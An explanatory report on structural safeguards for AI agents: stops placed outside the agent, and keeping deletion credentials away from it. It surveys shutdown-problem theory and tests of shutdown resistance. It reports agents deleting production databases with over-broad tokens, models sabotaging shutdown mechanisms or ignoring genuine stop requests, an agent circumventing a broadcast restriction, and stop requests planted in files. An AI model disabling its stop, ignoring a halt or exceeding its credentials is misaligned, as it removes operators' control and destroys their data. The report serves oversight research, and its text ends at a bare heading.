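# Structural safeguards for AI: shutdown a system cannot disable, and separating recommendation from the execution of irreversible actions

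## What structural safeguards are and what they act on

Structural safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI) limit what an AI system can do through how people build it and what they connect it to. Training and instructions influence what a system tends to do, but a structural safeguard is meant to hold whatever those tendencies are, because it does not depend on the system's cooperation. Two such safeguards concern AI systems that act with little supervision. One is a shutdown whose mechanism and authority both lie outside the system. The other lets the system recommend an irreversible action, such as deleting a company's records, but requires a separate person or program to decide whether to take the action and to carry it out.

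The approach comes from computer security. The hardware and the core of the operating system block programs from unauthorized access to protected resources, rather than relying on each program to leave them alone. In *Parallax*, Fokou (2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that the part of a system that reasons about actions should be unable to execute them.

### How a model's output becomes an action

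Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email or delete a file by itself. It needs a host program, which is ordinary software that runs the model, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. Developers often call this program a harness. A tool is any operation that the host program offers, from a web search to a command on a server. An agent is a model and a host program that together take actions over many steps.

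Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer first describes each tool and the inputs it takes. When the model's output contains a tool request, in a fixed format with the inputs filled in, the host program reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model as new input. The cycle repeats until an output contains no request. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, and AWS's *Tool use* documents it for models that customers access through Amazon's cloud.

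For most tools, the customer's own software executes the request and can inspect it first. For a few, including web search and one form of code execution, Anthropic's servers execute the request, and the customer usually sees it only after the operation has finished. A company that wants to check every action before it happens has to know which of its tools run on Anthropic's servers.

The host program can act on outside services because it holds credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let it use an account or service. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous technology, gives the example of an email. A model told to send an email only outputs a request, and the program that holds the account has to send it. Perez argues that because this program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an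 account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces. People can therefore place control outside the model.

An agent with only a few tools can still have broad access. Many agents have a command shell, a tool that accepts any command the machine understands, and the model can use it to read whatever that machine stores, including passwords. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this problem in Anthropic's own hosting service. In the early design, code written by the model ran in the same compartment of the server as the credentials, so an attacker who slipped instructions into the model's input only had to get the model to read its surroundings to obtain them. Anthropic's engineers considered limiting what the credentials allowed, but noted that this relies on an assumption about what the model cannot do with limited credentials, and models keep improving. Their "structural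 fix" was to keep the credentials where the model's code could not reach them.

### An example: the database agent

A hypothetical company keeps its customers' orders in databases rented from a cloud provider. It runs an agent that watches over the databases and their backups, and the agent needs the following tools.

| Tool | Credential it needs | How the company could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read storage use, load and the results of backup tests | Read-only key | Nothing to undo |
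| Draft a report or a change request | None | Discard the draft |
| Resize or reconfigure a database | Maintenance key | Restore the old settings |
| Make a new backup | Maintenance key | Remove the copy |
| Delete old backups | Deletion key | Only if another good copy exists |
| Delete a database | Deletion key | Only from a good backup |

Three parties oversee the agent. An on-call database administrator reads its drafts and approves or rejects changes. The head of operations can order it to halt. The cloud provider, which runs the databases, can suspend the company's account. Suppose the administrator tells the agent to reduce the storage bill, and the model outputs a proposal to delete every backup older than ninety days. If the host program holds the deletion key, a single request can delete them all.

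A similar case occurred at PocketOS, a small firm whose software manages rentals. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's production database and its backups with one call to the cloud provider Railway, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy for testing, when it hit a credentials problem. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it then used a token intended for a limited function which in practice carried broad permissions. In the table's terms, the apparent maintenance key was also a deletion key. An AI-generated summary in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under the entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production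 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage at 30 hours. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises giving agents the minimum access they need for the shortest time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

### What structural and behavioural safeguards can promise

A behavioural safeguard works through training or instructions. The company might write "never delete a backup without approval" into the prompt, the text that the host program gives the model. It might also choose a model that its developer has trained for corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown from those responsible for it. These measures change which outputs the model is likely to produce, so at best they make harmful requests rare. A structural safeguard changes what an output can cause. It covers every request the model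 could make, so relying on it does not require predicting the model's behaviour. For example, if the agent cannot obtain the deletion key, it cannot delete a backup, however it words the request.

OpenAI's Codex contains both kinds. As Bolin explains, the host program adds text to the prompt that lists the folders the agent may write to and says when it should ask permission. Separately, a sandbox, a software enclosure with its own limits, restricts the commands the agent runs through the Codex shell. The sandbox covers only that shell, so tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

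Instructions fail in ways that a fixed check does not. A model can lose its instructions. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, described an agent that launched several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of room for text, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. An attacker can also manipulate a model, because it reads its rules and the attacker's text through the same channel. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with a check in the host program that runs after the model chooses a tool and before the tool is called. This check runs every time, and nothing in the model's input can switch it off. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) also objects that rules in prompts rely on "the very entity being protected" to enforce them.

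The same paper acknowledges the opposite weakness. A fixed control can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address, but it cannot by itself stop the agent from sending too much information to an approved one. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a mathematical treatment of justified reliance on AI systems, states the general limit that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and can decide only on information that it observes. The paper also states that a safeguard keeps a property true throughout a run when the property holds at the start and every step preserves it, both the steps the safeguard allows and those outside its control.

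Suppose the property to preserve is that the company can restore its orders from at least one backup. A check on the agent's requests can refuse a deletion that would break this property, but it can't prevent a disk failure or an administrator's mistaken deletion from breaking it. The check's limited information matters as much. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for vetting changes to computing infrastructure, describes a database pruning command that is unsafe only because of the condition of the backups. If the company's recent backups have been failing their tests, the ones older than ninety days may be the only usable copies. The command to delete them is the same as it would be if the recent backups worked, so a check that examines only the command will allow it.

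A structural safeguard can also be built with a flaw. Another developer in the study of software-engineering agents recounted how an agent in a live system spent nearly an hour trying to get around a restriction that blocked it from broadcasting messages, and eventually found a flaw that let it do so. The word "structural" describes where a limit sits and what it depends on, so engineers still have to test whether the limit is sound. Training and instructions also remain useful, because they can help in cases that no one thought to write a rule for. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends fixed controls wherever people can state a security requirement outside the model, and probabilistic controls to reduce the remaining risk.

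### Shutdown, execution and irreversible actions

Shutdown here means that the host program executes no further requests from the agent until someone entitled to restart the agent does so. The model may remain intact on a server. The stop path is the chain from the first signal that something is wrong to the confirmed halt. The stop authority is the recognised power to order the halt, which the head of operations holds in the example. A halt should also leave the system in a safe state, in which it does no further harm and people can leave it alone. Stopping the agent halfway through moving a database could prevent this by leaving orders split between two places.

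A recommendation is an output that describes an action but does not affect the action's target until someone else acts on it. Execution makes the change. A post on the engineering forum of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) lists four levels: suggest, draft, route and execute. "Route" means preparing a change request and sending it to a person or a workflow step for approval. The first three levels are forms of recommendation, and only the last changes the database. Two components enforce the separation. An execution gate outside the model allows, refuses or escalates each proposed action, and an executor holds the credentials and carries out the actions that pass.

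An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with losses nearly as great as the harm itself. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) places "irreversible commitment" at the far end of a scale of permissions, after reading, drafting, reversible modification and external communication. The same type of action can belong at different points on such a scale. A deleted database, for example, is recoverable if a good copy survives where the same command cannot reach it. An agent deleted the whole production database at DataTalks.Club, which runs courses, but the cloud provider restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

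### Two claims that depend on each other

With these terms the two safeguards become two claims about a system:

1. The system must not be able to disable its own stop.
2. The system must not be able to carry out an irreversible action on its own decision.

Both claims are structural because they concern what the system is able to do. The first requires that no request from the model can block or delay a halt, even if the system's goal gives it a reason to avoid one. The database agent's keys must therefore not give it access to the shutdown mechanism or to the accounts of the people who use it. The second requires that the deletion key stay with an executor that acts only on approval from a source other than the agent. The agent can still argue for deleting the old backups, and a careless administrator can still approve it.

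Neither safeguard is enough without the other. A stop prevents an agent's next actions but cannot undo what it has already done. According to the OECD entry, the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, less time than a person needs to read an alert and find the right control. The Gulf News opinion piece *AI’s kill switch* argues that halting an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already passed to another system. Drawing on incidents in the summer of 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough". Irreversible actions therefore have to be controlled before they happen, which is what the gate is for.

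The gate holds back only the actions that someone has classed as irreversible. The database agent could still misread a report and reconfigure hundreds of databases one after another. Each change would be easy to reverse, but together they could take the company offline. The IET post warns that a wrong decision that would barely matter in one support ticket becomes an incident when repeated across 5,000. Only a halt can end a run like that, and it has to work while the agent is busy.

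The gate is also useless if the agent can change it. Suppose the maintenance key, which the agent needs for resizing databases, also permits edits to the access rules. The agent could then grant itself the right to delete and skip the administrator's approval. The same key might also let it change the stop's settings. The company therefore has to prevent the agent from changing the access rules, the gate's configuration or the stop path without approval, even though such edits can be reversed quickly and destroy no data.

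## Why a goal-directed system may work against its off switch

Keeping the database agent's keys away from the stop path matters more because the agent has a reason to interfere with it. Although developers do not build agents to value their own survival, staying on is useful for almost any task because a halted agent cannot finish its work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Instrumental convergence is the general idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, traces the argument to papers by Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), and disputes how much it proves.

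Words such as "prefer" and "want" are shorthand here for how an agent chooses. Thornley (2024) uses them the same way in *The shutdown problem* and requires only that an agent act as if it had preferences.

### The incentive in numbers

Suppose the agent's objective gives a finished task the value V and an unfinished one nothing. The agent finishes with probability 0.9 if it keeps running, but there is a 0.3 chance that the head of operations will halt it first. Leaving the off switch alone is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × V, or 0.63V. Disabling it is worth 0.9V, minus a deduction for the time, effort and risk involved. An agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value will therefore disable the switch whenever that deduction is less than 0.27V, the difference between 0.9V and 0.63V. The gain before the deduction is V multiplied by the chance of a halt and the chance of success,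 so it shrinks as a halt becomes less likely but stays above zero as long as a halt is possible.

The sum leaves out anything the agent might value besides the task. Thorstad objects that an agent with several goals may not do something just because it benefits one of them. If the database agent also counted defying a person as a loss of 0.4V, it would leave the switch alone. The argument therefore needs assumptions about which goals an agent has and how much weight it gives each. Thorstad is mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, and adds that one would badly set back many goals, so an agent pursuing them has a reason to accept a halt. This reason is weaker for ordinary failures, since a company losing its backups would set back few goals.

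Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that most goals favour staying on. Thorstad examines one such attempt, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023). Their argument starts with any reward function (a rule that scores situations) under which shutting down is the best choice in some new situation. If the score of the "off" state is swapped with that of a state the agent can return to repeatedly, shutting down is no longer best for an agent that gives enough weight to the future. If there are many such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has many counterparts that favour staying on.

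Turning this count into a probability requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad rejects the assumption because trained models carry over what they have learned to similar cases. In his example, a model that has learned to leave other people's garden snakes alone will probably also leave an albino snake alone, even if it has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how that agent will behave. These objections seem right, and they leave the counting arguments without a usable estimate of how often systems will resist. The sum above requires only an objective that rewards finishing and gives nothing for stopping,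 plus some way for the agent to affect the switch.

Several proposals try to design agents that lack this incentive. Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He includes competence because developers might reject an incompetent agent in favor of a useful one that is hard to stop.

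### Utility indifference

Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) and studied a remedy called utility indifference. An agent's utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The remedy adds a correction to this function so that shutting down scores the same as continuing would have.

In the example, the agent receives a credit of 0.9V if someone halts it. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.3 × 0.9V + 0.7 × 0.9V, which is 0.9V. Disabling the switch is worth 0.9V minus the value lost in doing so, so the agent gains nothing by it. The credit has to change with the agent's own estimate of its prospects. If the credit stayed at 0.9V while the chance of success fell to 0.5, continuing would be worth only 0.5V, and the agent would gain by getting itself halted. Thornley thinks this approach "shows some promise", but notes that Soares and colleagues themselves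 found several ways such agents fail to be reliably stoppable.

The arithmetic that removes an indifferent agent's motive to attack the switch also leaves the agent with no motive to protect it. If a software update breaks the switch, repairing it takes effort and does nothing to advance the agent's goal. If the program that listens for the stop signal takes up storage, an agent told to cut the storage bill has no reason to keep it. This falls short of Soares and colleagues' definition of a corrigible agent, reproduced by Thorstad, which includes a tendency to repair broken safety measures and to preserve people's ability to correct the system as it changes.

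### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how reinforcement learning agents respond to being repeatedly interrupted by people during training. These agents learn by trial and error from a reward score. According to Perez's summary, they can learn to avoid or seek interruptions, and only some algorithms can be made safe in this respect.

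The algorithms differ in how they score an action. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, scores an action by what the agent did next, interruptions included. Suppose the administrator often interrupts the database agent when it resizes databases during office hours. The recorded reward for daytime work falls, and the agent learns to resize databases at night, when nobody is there to interrupt. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, scores an action by the best course that could have followed it, so the interruption does not affect the score. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the finding that, with some limits on how often interruptions occur, off-policy methods learn the same best behaviour as they would have without interference.

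In the earlier calculation, this means the agent acts as if the chance of a halt were zero, so it gains nothing by disabling the switch. The protection depends on how the agent experiences the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong model it as a forced change of behaviour. If an off-policy learner instead experiences the halt as a state with no further reward, it will score that state as badly as any other dead end. And an agent that can read in an email that someone plans to halt it at five o'clock can work out the consequences without ever having been interrupted.

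### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the system should be uncertain about its own objective. In their model, the system aims to maximise what a human values but does not know exactly what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the system off; or switch itself off, which scores zero. Proposing and waiting is a recommendation in the sense used for the second safeguard.

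Suppose the database agent is considering a deletion that it thinks is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The administrator knows which value is correct but sometimes makes the wrong decision.

| The agent's choice | If the deletion is good | If it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Wait for an administrator who is always right | +10 | 0 | 7 |
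| Wait for one who is wrong 20% of the time | +8 | −2 | 5 |
| Wait for one who is wrong 40% of the time | +6 | −4 | 3 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for a perfect administrator beats acting by 3, because she blocks the deletion in exactly the cases where it would do harm. More generally, if U is the action's unknown value to the human, acting is worth the average of U and switching off is worth zero. Waiting for a perfect human is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, and it is greater than both whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The agent therefore has a positive reason to keep the off switch working, which utility indifference could not provide.

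The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the administrator is wrong with probability e in both cases, waiting is worth 7 − 10e. This falls to 4, the value of acting at once, when e reaches 0.3, which is also the agent's chance of being wrong if it acts at once. With equal stakes on both sides, waiting is better only while the human errs less often than the agent would alone. An agent that is 99% sure of its judgement will bypass anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that a completely certain agent will bypass a human who has any chance of error. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger a big red off switch.

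For a more realistic range of values, they assume that the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess).

Responsiveness here means how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. The first term is what the agent gains from the human's knowledge, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second is what the agent would lose if the off switch were triggered at random. An agent with a high estimate of the action's value (a large μ) and little uncertainty (a small σ²) will therefore tend not to wait for permission.

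Developers can't fix this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty reduces the value the system produces, and that the loss grows as the system has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their model, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information. If it had other sources, the agent might do better to disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide.

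Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, identify another way for people to look unreliable. Developers commonly train language models on human choices between pairs of answers, and usually require the person to pick one. Someone who cannot rank two answers may pick differently on different days, and the system treats this inconsistency as error. They prove that a system with no uncertainty about what the person values will then never choose to defer, even if the person is fully rational. They propose letting people say that two options are not comparable.

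### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley wanted to know how far the difficulty extends beyond agents that maximise a utility function. His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely, where these actions affect nothing except the chance of a press. He assumes the following:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
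- It predicts what it would choose at the next step, and uses that prediction to assess its present actions.
- It does not care whether it tampered with the button, only about the rest of what happens.
- Moving probability between two prospects that it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
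- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a larger chance of A, and a correspondingly smaller chance of B, to the reverse.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and will reliably try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

An agent could still avoid both outcomes if it had no preference about the button. Thornley's Second Theorem limits how often that can happen. It keeps the first and fifth assumptions and adds completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then any option it ranks above one it also ranks above the other, and any option it ranks below one it also ranks below the other.

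Thornley illustrates this with an agent trained to discover facts. Its run can be short or long, and it finds between zero and five facts in either case. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. Each short run can then tie with at most one long run, because the agent ranks every other long run above or below that one. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length to the other, which gives it a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

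The First Theorem assumes that interference takes no time or resources, but in practice it does. Thornley's Third Theorem covers this case. It again assumes completeness and the first and fifth conditions. It also assumes that numbers can represent how well the agent does at each step, that the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same numbers and the same moment of shutdown, and that in at least one case it would accept less now for more later. Thornley proves that such an agent will in some cases accept a worse result at an earlier step to prevent or cause a press at a later one, and that more patient agents will give up more.

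A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose the agent prefers finding five facts today and eight tomorrow to finding six each day. Suppose it also prefers finding six each day to finding six today and then shutting down. It must then prefer five today and eight tomorrow to six today and a shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to stay on tomorrow. The patience that leads to this result also makes an agent useful for long projects.

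To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, a designer has to make it violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley finds no easy choice among them. An agent that does not look even one step ahead is hardly useful. Training an agent to dislike tampering with the button seems more promising, but he argues that developers could not be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough to hold in every likely situation. He has since explored giving up completeness, so that the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length.

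Thorstad reports a test of this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button extended the game. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the game they chose. Thorstad objects that such an agent keeps choosing the short game half the time even if the long one offers far more coins, and that the resulting loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss.

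He also objects to the First Theorem. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to, because the request changes what the dog prefers. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. The request may be evidence that carrying on would do harm, as in the off-switch game, or the agent may simply care about doing what people ask. The objection is fair, because the theorem does not model the request, but it applies only to an agent that responds properly to requests. Structural safeguards are meant for cases where training has failed to produce such an agent.

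### Giving the stop command lexical priority

A simpler idea is to penalise disobedience. Suppose the agent loses 100 points if it ignores a stop command and earns 10 for each further task it completes. The agent then does better by ignoring the command if it expects to complete more than ten further tasks. With ordinary numbers, enough small gains always outweigh any fixed loss (the Archimedean property), so a larger penalty only raises the threshold.

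Benavoli and colleagues show that an infinite penalty does not help either. If obeying adds infinity to the score, then an obedient plan worth 5 and an obedient plan worth 7 both score infinity, so the agent could be stopped but would be useless because it could not tell which plan is better. Their solution is a lexicographic order, which ranks options the way a dictionary sorts words, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The agent first compares options by whether they comply with the human's instruction to stop or to continue, and compares their value for the task only if they tie. No amount of task value can then outweigh a stop command, and the agent can still choose the better of two obedient plans. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an agent with this ordering never blocks a shutdown the human has ordered or causes one the human has not ordered.

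An agent could fail to learn the ordering from examples. If the training data do not record whether the person had ordered a stop, the agent learns whichever answer was more common and gives it in either case. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend building in the top level and training only the task level. It is not obvious how a developer would do that with a language model, whose dispositions come from training.

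The model also does not cover what the agent does before anyone issues a stop command. An agent that would obey a stop command satisfies the top level whether or not one comes, so its preference between the two cases comes from the lower level, which ranks a finished task above an unfinished one. If it plans ahead, the agent would therefore still gain by persuading the head of operations that no halt is necessary.

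Strict priorities also cause trouble under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues note that an absolute rule against killing would forbid driving to get a coffee, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a stop command is easier to rank first because its meaning is relatively clear, but only if the system's surroundings allow it to stop safely. Turning off an aircraft's autopilot is acceptable because a qualified pilot is there to take over. Without such a person, something else has to bring the system to a safe state.

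### Conitzer's safety valve

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) argues that an agent that defers to people is safe only if they can judge when to stop it and then do so, and that they may be tempted to keep a profitable system running. He therefore considers making shutdown the system's primary goal, an idea he credits to earlier work, especially by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson. Useful work would be the secondary goal, which the system would pursue only because it cannot achieve the first.

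The design puts one sandbox inside another. The developers make the inner one so weak that any ability they would consider dangerous is enough to escape it, and they make the outer one as strong as they can. They put a simple, fast shutdown button between the two. For example, to guard against unsupervised internet access, they could set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown as soon as the system visits it. A weak system keeps working inside the inner sandbox, while one that has become dangerously capable gets out, presses the button and shuts down.

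Conitzer calls the basic argument "anything but watertight". A system whose goal is to be off might first launch other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or it might choose a destructive way to get shut down. The database agent, for example, might reach its goal fastest by doing something so harmful that the administrator has to halt it. If the inner sandbox is too strong, the system might be unable to escape but still able to manipulate the people it talks to. A company could also come to depend on a system that later finds the way out and stops. Conitzer is less worried that the system would waste time on escape attempts, and expects developers could make it give up after a short while.

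Conitzer says a proof of safety would have to assume four things. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system with abilities between the two before they build anything stronger. That system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop creating more powerful systems. If all of this holds, nobody builds a dangerous system, because an earlier one will have shut itself down and ended the programme. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". The last one could fail because a company could strengthen the inner sandbox and start again after its system shut itself down.

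### The objection that language models are not maximisers

Nearly all of the analysis above treats the system as an agent that consistently pursues stable preferences. A language model may have no such preferences. Thorstad notes that philosophers dispute whether artificial agents are well described as maximising goals. Conitzer observes that a goal in the prompt is only one of the things that shape a language model's output. If the database agent has no stable preferences, the incentive of 0.27V may not describe anything that happens inside it.

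Thornley answers that his theorems do not require a maximiser. They apply to any agent whose choices fit the conditions, whatever produces those choices, and developers are trying to build agents that pursue goals competently over many steps. This answers only part of the objection, since a model whose choices change with the wording of its prompt may violate several conditions at once. Some evidence does not depend on the theory. Perez cites controlled tests in which certain models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. A model that has learned always to finish its tasks could do this out of something like habit, without weighing what it would gain.

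If language models are not maximisers, the prediction that they will resist shutdown is less certain, but so are the proofs that the proposed remedies will prevent resistance. In the off-switch game, a system is guaranteed to defer only if it maximises expected value and holds sensible beliefs about what people want. Lexical priority works only if the system actually ranks its options in that order. Conitzer gives an example of how his own proposal could fail. A model trained to complete every objective it receives might delay its shutdown to finish the secondary goal, even if the prompt clearly told it to stop quickly.

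### Why the stop belongs outside the system

Thornley's example of a system that people can reliably shut down is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Whatever its preferences, MuZero does not know about an off switch and cannot affect one, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. A database agent that reads email will know about its off switch, but the company can still prevent it from affecting the switch. In the earlier calculation, disabling the switch is worth 0.27V because it lowers the chance of a halt from 0.3 to zero. If nothing the agent does can change that chance, the gain is zero for any goal, and also for a system with no coherent goals. Perez concludes that, since nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, the law should require permissions that limit beforehand what it can do and controls that do not depend on its cooperation.

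An outer stop still leaves a system some ways to avoid a halt. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, models shutdown with two decisions by the AI system and allows for a human command that immediately overrides the second. The system still makes the first decision itself. The database agent might use it to write a report that makes a failing migration look healthy. The head of operations would then be less likely to order a halt, even though the switch still worked.

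An outer stop works better when the system behind it cooperates. If an agent reports its errors honestly, people can see in time that they should halt it. If it responds to a warning by finishing or reversing a half-completed migration, it leaves the databases in a safe state, whereas suddenly cutting off its credentials might not. A cooperative agent also tries to defeat the outer control less often. Suppose the control fails against one attempt in a hundred. If an agent tries to get around it in every run, the stop fails in one run out of a hundred. If the agent tries in only one run out of a hundred, the stop fails in one run out of 10,000.

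The outer stop in turn reduces how much value the company has to give up to get the agent's cooperation. A developer who relies only on the agent's preferences may have to accept an agent that, like the coin-collecting one, is indifferent to longer and better runs, or one that is less useful because it is kept more uncertain than the facts justify. With a stop the agent cannot reach, ordinary training that makes it honest and usually willing to halt is still worth having, even though nobody can prove it will always work.

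## What tests and incidents show about stopping AI systems

The theory predicts that some agents will interfere with a halt, but not how often. Researchers have tried to measure this in two ways. Some place a shutdown mechanism where an agent can tamper with it, while others record what a working agent does after they ask it to stop. Stopping a system also requires someone to notice the danger and order the halt, and real incidents provide evidence about that human role.

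### Tampering with the shutdown mechanism

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish describe the best-known tampering tests in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave 13 language models a simple task in an environment that also contained a mechanism for shutting the model down before it finished. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes sabotaged the mechanism and completed the task. Rates differed widely between models, and the highest was the 97% that Perez cites, which occurred even though the model was explicitly told not to interfere.

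The rates also depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on where the researchers put it. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising, since developers normally intend the system prompt to take priority. A company that adds "always allow shutdown" to its agent's standing rules can't assume that the agent will follow it.

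In these tests, the model had access to the mechanism meant to stop it. The results show what can happen without a structural safeguard, so the 97% figure does not apply to an agent that cannot reach its off switch.

### Ignoring a request to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) examined a different question, whether an agent stops when someone tells it to, in seven newer models. For each test, they cut off a recording of an agent at work at a chosen point, inserted a request to stop and asked the model for its next output. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the host program to check the request's digital signature, which confirms that the operator sent it. They counted postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task as non-compliance.

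The recordings covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). There were 63,000 tests in total, using six versions of the request and ten positions in each recording.

Across all models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Three models accounted for most of it: Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Qwen failed to comply with 11.7% of requests on Terminal-Bench but only 0.9% on SWE-bench, so a good result on one kind of work is weak evidence about another. Even a low rate can matter in a large deployment. If a company orders 1,000 agents to halt and 0.3% do not comply, three keep running.

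The signature check helps to separate agents that doubt a request from agents that disregard one they know to be genuine. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the request, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. Multiplying these shares by the overall failure rates shows that agents verified but did not follow about 0.9% of all requests on SWE-chat, 0.2% on SWE-bench and 0.4% on Terminal-Bench. The SWE-chat figure is partly a result of the scoring, which counted postponing as a failure. Among the SWE-chat failures whose stated reasons the researchers classified, 18.5% were cases in which the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

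Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In another set of tests, they hid a stop request in files and query results that the agent read during its task. The correct response was to ignore the request. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Stops caused by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
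| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, a model can't verify whether a line of text is an order or an attack. Fable 5 and Qwen rarely obeyed planted requests, but they also ignored many genuine ones. Gemini obeyed nearly all the genuine requests and most of the planted ones, so an attacker could halt it by leaving a sentence in a file. The first two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the tests without the check used one position in each recording instead of ten. However, the increases for Qwen, Kimi and Fable 5 are probably too large for this difference to explain.

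Open refusal was uncommon on the two benchmarks. In 77% of the failures without a signature check, the model carried on with the task without refusing or postponing. An operator who watches only for refusals would miss most of these cases. The host program should instead check whether the agent is still making requests.

### Self-preservation, unfinished work or confused instructions

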